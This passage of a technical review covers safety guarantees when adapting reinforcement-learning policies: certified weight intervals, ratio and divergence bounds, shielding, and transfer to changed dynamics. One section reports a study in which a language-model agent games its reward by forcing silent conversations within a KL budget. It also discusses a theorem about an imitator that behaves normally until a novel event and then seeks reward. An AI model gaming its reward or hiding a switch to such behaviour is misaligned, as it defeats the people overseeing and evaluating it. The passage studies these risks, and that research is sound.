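
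The largest box can be less useful for learning the next task than a smaller one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their program kept adding volume by widening the ranges of weights that had little effect on the output, while the weights that the next task needed stayed almost fixed. The boxes that allowed the best learning appeared early in the search, so the researchers save several and choose among them later. Having some data from the new task in advance also helps. In one digit-recognition test, the network reached an accuracy of 0.20 on the second task inside an ordinary box. When they used such data to decide which 82.5 percent of the weights to freeze, accuracy rose to 0.73, although results varied widely between runs.

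The third phase, which is the simplest, keeps each weight within its range during training. If the range for a weight is 0.9 to 1.1 and a gradient step moves it to 1.15, the program sets it to 1.1. The robot can then run the trained network directly, whereas the method of Cloete and colleagues solves an optimization problem before every action.

SafeAdapt also permits changes that a ratio limit would forbid, which matters because a new task usually requires a new route. The new policy may switch from one safe action to another, even if the base policy almost never chose the second one, and its actions in harmless states can be completely different.

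### Results on two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with EWC and with unconstrained training, using PPO for all three. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. The last two columns show the average reward per episode on each task.

| Environment and method | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe source episodes | Source reward | Downstream reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
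| Frozen Lake 4×4, unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake 4×4, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The Frozen Lake result is stronger. Without adaptation, the base policy never reached the goal in the downstream layout. All three methods fixed this, but only SafeAdapt kept the policy safe in the source layout. EWC preserved safety in most critical states, but four in ten of its episodes in the source layout were still unsafe.

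On Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt had no accidents to prevent, so its advantage was the certificate for states the agent did not visit. The box also did not preserve the agent's skill at collecting good apples. The base policy earned 1.96 on the source task, and after adaptation SafeAdapt earned less than half that.

A further test used lakes of three sizes with a different arrangement of holes. After unconstrained training, the policy chose safely in only about half of the critical states, and every source episode was unsafe. With EWC, the share of safe episodes was 0.30 on the 4×4 lake, 0.10 on the 6×6 lake and 0.12 on the 8×8 lake. SafeAdapt kept all source episodes safe, but its downstream reward fell from 1.00 on the two smaller lakes to 0.88 on the largest, where both other methods still earned 1.00. (An average of 0.88 fits seven successes in eight runs. Ten runs that each earn 0 or 1 cannot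 produce it.)

The Frozen Lake task was easier because the network's input includes an indicator of the current task as well as the agent's position. If the indicator is 0 on the source task and 1 on the downstream task, the weights attached to it have no effect on the source task. Their ranges can then be as wide as the engineers like, and training can use them to learn a new route. Without the indicator, the network would have to output the same action at the same position in both layouts, so if the only path across the new lake crossed a square that used to be a hole, no certified policy could take it. The Poisoned Apple input has no indicator, but it shows where the good and poisoned apples are, so the network can also distinguish the two layouts.

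### What the certificate costs

The most restrictive requirement is the complete list of critical states. A small grid has only a few dozen positions, but a robot with ten sensors, each rounded to ten levels, has ten billion possible readings. With continuous readings the list would be infinite, so the current method does not apply to the wheeled robot that crosses a room. The labels must also be correct, because the certificate does not cover a hole that is missing from the list.

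The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. Lowering the temperature during certification does not extend the guarantee to an agent that samples its actions. The ratio bound, by contrast, requires a continuous policy to stay random. PPO samples actions during training, so the certificate covers each intermediate policy only when that policy runs without this exploration.

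An existing policy may not qualify at first, so Anisimov and colleagues trained their base policies further on the safety labels, aiming for a safe choice in every critical state. If the base policy still fails the check, SafeAdapt stops, because no certified box can surround an unsafe policy.

Depth can also make the check fail on a box that contains only safe networks. Suppose the safe action's score is always exactly twice the unsafe one, and both depend on the same chain of weights, one per layer. Each weight is 1 after training and may vary by 10 percent. With three layers, the lowest safe score is 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46 and the highest unsafe score is 1.1³ = 1.33, so the box passes. With four layers, the scores are 1.31 and 1.46, so it fails. Ten layers would pass only if the ranges shrank to about 3.4 percent. Gowal and colleagues avoid this imprecision in the final scores by bounding their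 difference directly, but that does not help with similar imprecision inside the network.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect early layers to be the most restricted, because errors in the bounds grow as they pass through later layers. In a deep network, the early layers may end up effectively frozen. The policies in SafeAdapt's experiments had only two hidden layers, with 64 units each for Frozen Lake and 256 for Poisoned Apple. In their work with large language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified and retrained only a single linear layer on top of each model's fixed output.

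Anisimov and colleagues mention tighter verification methods, which can improve the bounds but take longer to run. Gowal and colleagues found that networks can adapt during training until the interval bounds become tight. Their result concerns changes to the input rather than the weights, but similar training might produce base policies with larger safe boxes.

Even with perfect bounds, the certificate covers only the source task and does not guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task. The engineers can find out whether it does only by training inside the box.

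### Why not block unsafe actions as they arise?

Engineers with a complete list of safe actions could instead write a small program that replaces any unsafe action the network picks with the most probable safe one. This would be simpler, and the robot would be just as safe on the source task, however deep its network. The engineers could also train the network without any limits. With labels for the downstream task, the same program could protect the robot there too.

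This idea is a simple form of shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat safety as a game in which the environment picks any outcome the model allows and the agent responds. They compute all states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of them. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

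One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 94 litres, the level could reach 100 before it may close. The shield therefore keeps the valve shut above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield prevents every violation as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes shields easier to build by presenting a tool that generates the model automatically from a grid-world simulator and computes the shield once, before training. SafeAdapt's experiments also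 used grid worlds.

Anisimov and colleagues reply that a shield does not certify the policy itself, must work during every run, and may hide that the policy has forgotten how to act safely. Alshiekh and colleagues' own account supports part of this, since an agent may keep choosing unsafe actions if the shield replaces them, and the shield therefore has to stay on after training.

The reply is most convincing when the network might run without its shield, for instance after someone copies it to another machine or the shield's software crashes. It is less convincing in the grid worlds of the experiments, where a table of safe actions is very simple software and engineers could detect any forgetting from a log of blocked actions. Engineers who have the resources for both could also put a shield around a certified network.

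Shields could also improve SafeAdapt's labels, which account for only the next step. At 94 litres, opening the valve is safe for the next second, so the labelling function would allow it. Two seconds later the tank could hold 98 litres with the valve still locked open, and no action would be safe. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, which would mark opening the valve at 94 litres as unsafe.

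## How the ratio bound grows with the length of an episode

The ratio bound ε × α^T gets weaker with every decision, unlike a SafeAdapt certificate. Cloete and colleagues tested how useful the bound is in practice on the simulated robot that must reach a goal without entering a hazard.

### The reach-avoid experiment

The robot has 44 sensor readings, 32 of which measure its distance from the goal and the hazard in 16 directions. An episode ends when the robot enters the goal or the hazard, or when time runs out. The base policy's bound of ε = 0.009 does not cover earlier versions of the policy, which caused several violations during training.

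Cloete and colleagues kept T small by cutting the time limit to 21 decisions and letting the robot choose a new action only a tenth as often as the simulator's default setting allows. At the default frequency, the same journey could take 210 decisions, and α would have to stay below about 1.012 instead of 1.12 for a tolerated risk of 0.1. But a robot that decides less often also reacts more slowly, so this approach suits a slow vehicle better than a fast one.

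The limit of 21 allows the largest α before the bound reaches 1. Users who tolerate a risk of only 0.1 might do better with a slightly longer limit, because they need a smaller α and so the lower ε from a longer limit matters more.

Cloete and colleagues then compared two ways of making the robot faster:

- They trained one network separately, with no regard for the hazard, and projected it onto the permitted policies afterwards. Without the projection, this network drives straight at the goal and through the hazard.
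- They trained other networks with Projected PPO, which applies the projection during training. Each value of α had its own network.

They ran 1,000 test episodes at each setting, with values of α up to 100. Every setting used the same random numbers to choose actions, so the differences between settings come from α and the training.

| α | Prior bound | Posterior bound, Projected PPO | Average decisions to the goal, pre-trained network | Average decisions to the goal, Projected PPO |
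|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | about 0.025 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | about 0.025 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 100 | vacuous | about 0.025 | 11.3 | 12.0 |

The prior bound reaches 1 when α is about 1.25. Up to that value, the posterior bounds for both kinds of network stay near 0.025.

Even 0.025 probably overstates the risk, because 1,000 episodes are few for such high confidence. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, a test of 1,000 episodes gives a bound of 0.016 if there are no violations, and 0.025 if there are three or four. The base policy's record implies four or five violations per 1,000 episodes, so the test gives no sign that the faster policies were more dangerous. The prior bound is based on ten times as many episodes, so it is lower than the test's bound up to an α of about 1.05.

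At α = 1.12, episodes become 2.1 percent shorter, but the guaranteed limit on the risk rises elevenfold to 0.1, or 1 violation in 10 episodes. The gain in speed is small for such a high limit. The engineers could establish the same limit, with the same failure probability, by testing the new policy for 153 episodes without a violation. The prior bound is still worth having if those episodes would be dangerous, because it holds from the first run.

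At α = 100 the theorem allows the risk to grow by a factor of 10⁴², so it guarantees nothing. The pre-trained network's average path now crosses the hazard, and its violation rate is much higher. The Projected PPO network turns more sharply than the base policy but still drives around the hazard. Cloete and colleagues conclude that a network learns to behave better when it trains through the projection. That is plausible, but either of two other differences in training could also explain the result. First, the pre-trained network could cross the hazard without ending the episode, so its training did not discourage crossing, whereas under Projected PPO entering the hazard ended the episode and the robot lost all later reward. Second, the Projected PPO network started from the base policy's weights.

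### Why a better proof cannot close the gap

The following two constructed cases have the same base risk, the same α and the same number of decisions, but very different outcomes.

In the first example, a heater damages its tank only if the control program switches it on at all 21 decisions. The base policy switches it on with probability 0.8 each time, so its risk is 0.8²¹, or about 0.009. A new policy that always switches it on has a ratio α of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a risk of 1, which equals the ratio bound. If the new policy instead switches it on with probability 0.896, α is 1.12 and the risk is 0.896²¹, or about 0.1, which also equals the bound. We can construct such an example for any ε, α and T for which the bound is at most 1, so no formula that uses only these three numbers can give a tighter valid bound in that range.

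In the second case, a robot walks along a ledge and falls if it slips at any of its 21 decisions. The base policy slips with probability 0.00044 per decision, which also gives a risk of about 0.009. A new policy makes each slip 1.25 times as likely, which raises the risk to about 0.0115, or 1.25 times the old one, although the ratio bound is still 1.

The wheeled robot's results look more like the ledge than the heater, but the engineers can't know this in advance without knowing something about how violations happen. If they know that a violation depends on only five decisions, they can replace α²¹ with α⁵, which reduces the factor from 108 to about 3 at α = 1.25.

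Cloete and colleagues write that the bound is exact only in the trivial case of α = 1, because the proof multiplies all of the base policy's probabilities by α, and for any larger α the results add up to more than 1. This reasoning is correct for all trajectories taken together, since they can't all become more likely. But the harmful trajectories can receive the entire increase while the harmless ones become less likely, as in the heater example.

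The proof also allows a more flexible limit. Suppose the policy ratios in an episode may multiply to at most 11.1. The program starts with a limit of 11.1 and, after every decision, divides it by the policy ratio of the chosen action. The next action's ratio may not exceed the result. No trajectory can then become more than 11.1 times as likely, so the bound is still 0.1. But the robot could triple the probability of a useful action at two bends and follow the base policy everywhere else. Whenever it takes an action that has become less likely, the limit rises. Cloete and colleagues used the same α at every decision in their experiment.

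### Using the average squared ratio

The ratio bound assumes that every action on the way to a violation becomes as likely as the limit allows. On most trajectories, some actions become more likely and others less. We can account for this by limiting an average instead of a maximum.

Let W be a trajectory's importance-sampling weight, the product of its policy ratios, and let V be 1 if the trajectory violates the safety property and 0 otherwise. The new policy's risk is the average of W × V over the base policy's trajectories. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product:

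new risk ≤ √(average of W² × average of V²) ≤ √(ε × average of W²)

The last step holds because V² equals V, so its average is the base policy's risk.

The average of W² also grows exponentially with T, but more slowly than the ratio bound. If a Gaussian policy's mean shifts by m standard deviations and its spread stays the same, the average is exp(m²T), so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations multiplies it by about 1.01 per decision. For the same shift, the ratio bound grows by a factor of about 1.108 per decision, even with the smaller spread that the bound requires.

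The table gives the resulting limits for a shift of 0.1 in one action component, assuming that ε is 0.009 at both lengths.

| Method | New spread as a share of the old | T = 21 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound | 0.95 | 0.078 | vacuous |
| Average squared ratio | 0.95 | 0.110 | 0.190 |
| Average squared ratio | 1 | 0.105 | 0.156 |
| Best power of the ratio | 1 | 0.033 | 0.118 |
| Exact worst case | 1 | 0.028 | 0.086 |

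With 21 decisions, the ratio bound is lower than the squared-ratio bound. The ratio bound exceeds 1 after about 46 decisions, while the squared-ratio bound for an unchanged spread stays below 1 for about 470.

The main disadvantage of the squared ratio is the square root of ε. Even if the policy does not change at all, the bound rises from 0.009 to 0.095. For a very safe base policy the loss is worse, since a risk of one in a million becomes one in a thousand. Higher powers reduce this loss. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives for any power k above 1

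new risk ≤ (average of Wᵏ)^(1/k) × ε^(1 − 1/k)

As k grows, this approaches ε times the largest value of W, which is the idea behind the ratio bound. The logarithms of such averages are, up to a constant factor, known as Rényi divergences. For the Gaussian shift, the best choice of k gives

new risk ≤ exp(−(√L − √D)²)

where L = ln(1/ε) and D = m²T/2, as long as D is below L. D is the KL divergence for the entire episode.

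For this shift, we can calculate the worst case exactly. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, shows that the new risk is highest when the trajectories that violate the safety property are exactly those with the highest W. The new risk is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + m√T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a robot might fail if its random steering errors add up to too large a drift to the left. A new policy that steers slightly further left at every decision makes this failure more likely.

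The ratio bound is stricter than it needs to be. With a tolerated risk of 0.1, the exact formula allows the policy to shift by 0.24 standard deviations at each of 21 decisions, about twice what the ratio bound allows. Over 100 decisions, it allows 0.11, while the ratio bound allows 0.024. The shift allowed by the exact formula falls in proportion to 1/√T, rather than 1/T as under the ratio bound. It still falls because small shifts in the same direction can accumulate. If the policy shifts by 0.1 standard deviations at each of 1,000 decisions, the worst-case risk rises from 0.009 to 0.79.

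### Language models and thousands of decisions

A language model is a policy too. Its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Responses often run to thousands of tokens. Even a maximum ratio of 1.01 per token allows a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. To keep the factor at 10 over 4,096 tokens, α would have to be at most 1.00056.

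Engineers may not even be able to keep two copies of the same model this close. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that companies usually generate text with one program and train the model with another, and that the two programs round numbers differently. The effect is greatest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. Even a small rounding difference can make the two copies use different parts, and one copy may then give a token a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.001. Under a limit of 1.00056, engineers could infer little about one copy from a safety test of the other.

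Limiting the ratio for the whole response avoids the dependence on length. For example, the engineers could let the original model write ten responses and use a scoring program to pick the best. The chosen response can break a rule only if at least one of the ten does, so the risk is at most ten times the original model's risk, however long the responses are.

### What a KL budget allows

Developers usually limit the KL divergence from the original model instead of the policy ratio. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a fixed limit per token makes the total limit grow linearly with length, not exponentially. For example, a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

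To see what such a budget allows, consider an event with probability ε under the original model, and let p be its probability after training. If we record only whether the event happened, the KL divergence cannot increase. A total budget of K nats therefore requires

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ K

The table gives the largest p that satisfies this condition.

| Original probability | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
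|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |

An event that the original model never produces stays impossible under any finite budget. But making a rare event certain takes only ln(1/ε) nats, where ε is its original probability. With a budget of 10 nats, training can make an event that happens once in 22,000 responses happen every time.

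A limit on the ratio restricts rare events much more tightly than a limit on KL divergence does. If no response can become more than ten times as likely, an event with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000. That ratio limit also keeps the KL divergence to at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats alone would let the same event rise to about 20 percent.

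In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed how a trained model can use such a budget. They trained an agent to play the teacher in 256-token written conversations with a student. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. The agent earned more reward when a second program rated the student's replies as more positive.

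The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty on each token's KL divergence. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer constrained it. With a larger penalty, the agent never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a network that cannot exceed a given KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few turns, because once a conversation contains several empty turns, silence is easy to predict and continuing it uses almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent could not force silence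 every time but came fairly close. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat agent in about 85 percent of cases and above the 20-nat agent in about 89 percent.

With the same total KL budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to count total KL divergence rather than divergence per token.

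The experiment was small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little. A silent teacher also isn't dangerous. But the result agrees with the calculation above, since the agent used nats to start an unlikely pattern and then needed few more to continue it.

### When the base policy only imitates a trusted one

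A language model imitates the people who wrote its training text, but imperfectly. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes a KL limit weaker still. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001 because its training text was too limited to rule the action out. The people's behaviour then diverges from the model's by only 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the model would have zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people.

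Their main theorem applies this idea to an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could explain the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves like the people until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Data from before the event cannot lower this program's weight relative to the ordinary explanation. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the program keeps at least about 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the ordinary explanation. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to the reward-seeking behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 21 nats, even if no person would ever act that way.

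More training data helps very little. Simple events stop being new once they have occurred in the data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not directly confirm the theorem. Their argument also matters less when the engineers test the model itself instead of relying on the good behaviour of the people it imitates, because a test includes any dangerous action that the model takes on its own. But after 6,905 clean responses, the engineers can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that the risk is at most 0.001, and a budget of 6.9 nats is enough to make an event with that probability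 certain.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It considers several plausible models of the people being imitated and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, limiting the KL divergence from this policy is at least as strict as limiting the divergence from the people's own policy. However, nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large language model, and an ensemble of models might not include the correct one.

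### Trust-region bounds for long responses

The older trust-region bounds grow with the square of the horizon, which has also been a problem in research on training language models. These bounds limit the error of the surrogate, which estimates the new policy's reward from the old policy's data. Li and colleagues calculate the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token. For T tokens, the classical formula is T(T − 1) × 0.0001. It gives 0.99 for 100 tokens, which already rules out almost nothing, and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens.

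They then improve the bound in several steps. The classical proof adds up the chance of disagreement at every token, and the total can exceed 1 even though it stands for a probability. Capping it at 1 lowers the error bound from 1,677 to 114. Adding up the KL divergences before converting the total to a total variation distance makes that distance grow with the square root of the number of tokens, and the error bound falls to 35. Finally, they assume that the KL divergence for the whole response is only 0.01 nats, which is possible if most tokens hardly change. This lowers the error bound to 8.2, or to 4.1 if they also know the total variation distances directly.

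The error bound of 4.1 is about 400 times better than the classical bound. Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first non-vacuous ones for long responses, but a bound of 4.1 is still vacuous for a reward that cannot exceed 1. For safety, their assumption that the total variation distance is 0.05 for the whole response is more useful than the bound. It means that the probability of any violation can rise by at most 0.05, and the engineers don't need the surrogate to show this. For rare violations, though, an increase of 0.05 could be many times the original risk.

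Li and colleagues' training method, Trust Region Masking, ignores every response in which at least one token exceeds a KL threshold. This affects which responses the model learns from but does not directly limit how far the model moves. The theorem requires the threshold to hold in every context the model can reach, in which case the method has nothing to remove. If the threshold is exceeded in any of those contexts, the bound is invalid. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the share of accepted responses as a warning sign.

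In experiments on mathematics problems, masking kept the training of an 8-billion-parameter model stable, while PPO's clipping made it less stable. Loose limits on the largest and the average KL divergence each failed alone but worked together. In the combination that worked, the limit on the largest divergence was 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in the paper's calculation. With that limit alone and 4,096 tokens, the paper's worst-case formulas give an error of about 2,600. The stable training is useful in practice, but the theorem does not explain it.

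CPPO, the method proposed in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), limits changes to early tokens more strictly than changes to later ones. A change to a token affects everything that follows, so its weight in the error bound is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In a response of 4,096 tokens, the first token counts 4,095 times as much as the second to last. CPPO also limits the average change up to each point in the response, so a model that has already moved far from its old behaviour can change less from then on.

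If d is the limit for a single token and b is the limit on the running average, the running-average limit multiplies the error bound by b/d. When b is a tenth of d, the bound is a tenth as large, but it still grows with T(T − 1). CPPO also works by leaving out parts of the training data, so it does not strictly enforce the limits that its theorem assumes. Mao and colleagues report that CPPO had the best average scores among the methods they compared on three sets of competition mathematics problems. As with Trust Region Masking, these experiments measured reasoning and not safety.

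Several recent methods no longer limit the policy ratio. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces PPO's test of a single token's ratio with a limit on how far the whole next-token distribution can move, measured by total variation distance or KL divergence. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) also uses a divergence but applies a smooth penalty instead of a sharp cutoff. The usual argument is that a ratio limit is too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones.

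That is a good argument when the aim is a higher average reward, but it can be a bad one for safety. A method that limits only the total variation distance treats a rise in a dangerous token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 like a harmless change from 0.50 to 0.51.

The variance of the ratio is a possible compromise. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses it because ordinary clipping mostly affects low-probability tokens and so discards useful training signals. The variance clearly separates the two changes in the example above, at about 0.98 for the dangerous token and 0.0004 for the harmless change. The bound from the squared ratio also applies, because the average squared ratio is the variance plus 1. But to guarantee a risk of at most 2√ε over a long response of 4,096 tokens, the engineers would have to keep the variance below about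 0.00034 in every context, which would rule out even the harmless change from 0.50 to 0.51.

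## What the old policy's record cannot show about the new policy

The ratio bound becomes infinite if the new policy takes an action that the base policy never took. Better analysis of the same record cannot fix this, because the record may look the same whether that action is safe or deadly.

### Two buildings with the same record

Suppose a delivery robot passes an open doorway in every episode, and its base policy never turns into it. The doorway leads to a storeroom in one building and to a staircase in another, otherwise identical building, where a robot that turns in will fall. The robot's sensors cannot detect the stairs from the corridor. Under the base policy, every trajectory has the same probability in both buildings, so no number of episodes can show where the doorway leads.

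The engineers now want to certify a new policy that always turns into the doorway, using any calculation whose only inputs are the old record and the two policies. For 95 percent confidence, the bound must be correct for at least 95 percent of the records the robot might produce. In the staircase building the new policy always falls, so the calculation must give an upper bound of 1 on the violation probability at least 95 percent of the time. Each record is equally likely in the storeroom building, so the calculation gives this uninformative bound just as often there, even though the new policy is safe.

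If the new policy turns into the doorway in only 2 percent of episodes, the same argument requires a bound of at least 0.02. A limit on the total variation distance gives a bound close to this minimum, because it adds 0.02 to the bound on the base policy's risk. A prior bound can therefore still be useful when the new policy takes an action the base policy never took, but only if the engineers count every such action as a violation.

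### Actions that the record rarely contains

Suppose the base policy turns into the doorway in 1 of every 10,000 episodes and the new policy does so in half of them, a ratio of 5,000. A test of 10,000 base episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no turn. If the engineers took a record with no turns as proof that the new policy's risk is below 0.5, they would be wrong in 37 percent of these 10,000-episode tests in the staircase building. They would need about 30,000 episodes per test to reduce that rate to 5 percent.

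Even then, they have only ruled out a doorway that is always fatal. To show with 95 percent confidence that the new policy's risk is at most 0.1, they need about 150,000 base episodes without a fall, which would include about 15 turns. Fifteen safe turns show that a turn causes a fall at most 18 percent of the time. The new policy makes the turn in half its episodes, so its risk is at most about 0.09.

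Testing the new policy directly would establish the 0.1 limit with 29 clean episodes, but the old policy's record has to be about 5,000 times as long because the ratio is 5,000. The same holds for continuous actions. A Gaussian policy gives every motor force some probability density, but draws a force more than five standard deviations from the mean only about once in 1.7 million decisions.

Any prior bound that uses only the record must therefore weaken as the new policy moves probability onto actions that the base policy rarely took. To keep the bound useful when violations are rare, the engineers must either limit the policy ratio in some form or use knowledge from outside the record, such as a floor plan that shows the stairs.

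*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly holds that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Cloete and colleagues assume little about the environment in their ratio bound, but their base policy had already run for thousands of episodes, and somebody had to accept the risk of running it before its safety was known.

### What smooth dynamics add

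*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the ratio limit with assumptions about the dynamics. It assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise. The engineers have an approximate model of that function, perhaps from a simulator, and know a bound B on the size and irregularity of the model's error. They also need at least one starting policy that keeps the expected cost below its limit, with some margin, under every function consistent with B.

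Under these assumptions, a recorded action provides evidence about similar actions. The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. A common version of this model has a length scale, which is roughly the distance over which the dynamics change noticeably. After a single observation without noise, the prediction can be wrong by at most 0.10B for an action a tenth of a length scale away, and by at most 0.80B for an action a full length scale away. At three length scales, the limit is almost B, which is practically the same as with no observation.

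The robot could therefore learn to push slightly harder than it ever has, but it would learn little about a distant doorway. A staircase also changes the dynamics abruptly. If the engineers choose a B too small to allow such a change, their certificate may be wrong in the staircase building. If they choose a larger B, fewer policies pass, and there may be no safe starting policy. They cannot determine the correct B from the old record alone.

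Checking a policy against every function that B allows is usually too difficult, so the method draws M functions at random and requires the policy to be safe under each of them, with a margin. The proof works if at least one of the M functions is close to the true dynamics everywhere. This has a failure probability of at most δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of components in the state. The number φ measures how rarely a random function comes close, and it grows as the engineers demand a closer match. With δ = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 1, a state with two components needs about 1,200 functions. With six components, the number is about 200 million. In practice, far fewer functions gave safe policies, in simulation and on real robots, but the theorem does not cover those smaller samples.

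An advantage of this approach over the ratio bound is that a policy can pass the check before it runs even if it always takes a single exact action. However, the guarantee concerns expected cost and depends on the form of the noise. According to the paper, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy is expected to grow exponentially with episode length when the noise is not Gaussian.

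### When the dynamics change

A record can also become outdated when the environment changes. In 2017, Held and colleagues observed that research on policy transfer had mostly tried to reduce the number of samples needed in a new environment, and had not examined what can go wrong when a policy first runs there, before it has adapted.

The ratio theorem still applies to changed dynamics if the engineers can limit the change. Let p₀ and p₁ be the old and new dynamics. Suppose that for every state, action and next state

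p₁(s′ | s, a) π₁(a | s) ≤ c p₀(s′ | s, a) π₀(a | s)

and that no starting state becomes more than c₀ times as likely. Then the new violation probability is at most ε × c₀ × c^T.

For example, suppose a robot on ice veers off course with probability 0.10 at each step. If the ice becomes smoother and the probability rises to 0.11, the dynamics ratio is 1.1. Over 21 decisions, this raises the base bound from 0.009 to 0.067 even if the policy stays the same. If the new policy also has a maximum policy ratio of 1.12, then c can be as high as 1.1 × 1.12 = 1.232, and the bound rises to 0.72. A change in the starting states matters much less, because c₀ enters the product only once.

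Engineers need to know how the environment might change to use this version, because Cloete and colleagues require all possible changes to lie within the stated limits.

Deterministic dynamics cause a more serious problem. Suppose a command used to move the robot exactly 10.0 centimetres and now moves it 10.1. The old environment gave the new position a probability of zero, so the ratio is infinite, as it would be even for a shift of a thousandth of a millimetre. Adding Gaussian noise with the same spread before and after the change does not help, because the ratio of two Gaussians with different means has no maximum.

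Limits on the average ratio still work if there is enough noise. If the random error in the robot's movement has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a shift of 0.1 centimetres is a tenth of a standard deviation. Over 21 decisions, that shift can raise a risk of 0.009 to at most 0.028, the same limit as for a policy shift of that relative size. The guarantee is worse for a more precise robot. If the standard deviation is 0.01 centimetres, the same shift is ten standard deviations and the bound is vacuous.

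*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* measures the change with an optimal-transport cost, which depends on how far probability has to move. A shift from 10.0 to 10.1 centimetres therefore counts as small even without noise. The method trains the policy on worst-case virtual transitions, without changing how it collects data. But a small shift can still be dangerous, since one more millimetre at the edge of the stairs can make the robot fall. Engineers still need to know how displacement affects safety.

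### From a simplified model to the full machine

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* gives an explicit formula for how much safety is lost when a policy moves from a simplified model to the full machine. In its example, a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) reaches any commanded tilt immediately in the simplified model, but the full machine's controller needs time to get there.

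The theorem assumes that the drone's position does not affect how it tilts, and that both models move the drone identically when the actual tilt equals the commanded one. The starting positions must have the same distribution. It then uses four numbers:

- e₀, the expected tracking error at the start, which is the difference between the commanded and actual tilt
- a, the share of this error that remains after each step, which is below 1
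- b, the additional error for each degree by which the command changes
- L, the largest change in the next position's distribution, in total variation distance, for each degree of error

Let D be an upper limit on the total expected change in the commands over the episode. If the policy has a violation probability of at most δ on the simplified model, the full machine stays safe up to time T with probability at least

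1 − δ − L(e₀ + bD)/(1 − a)

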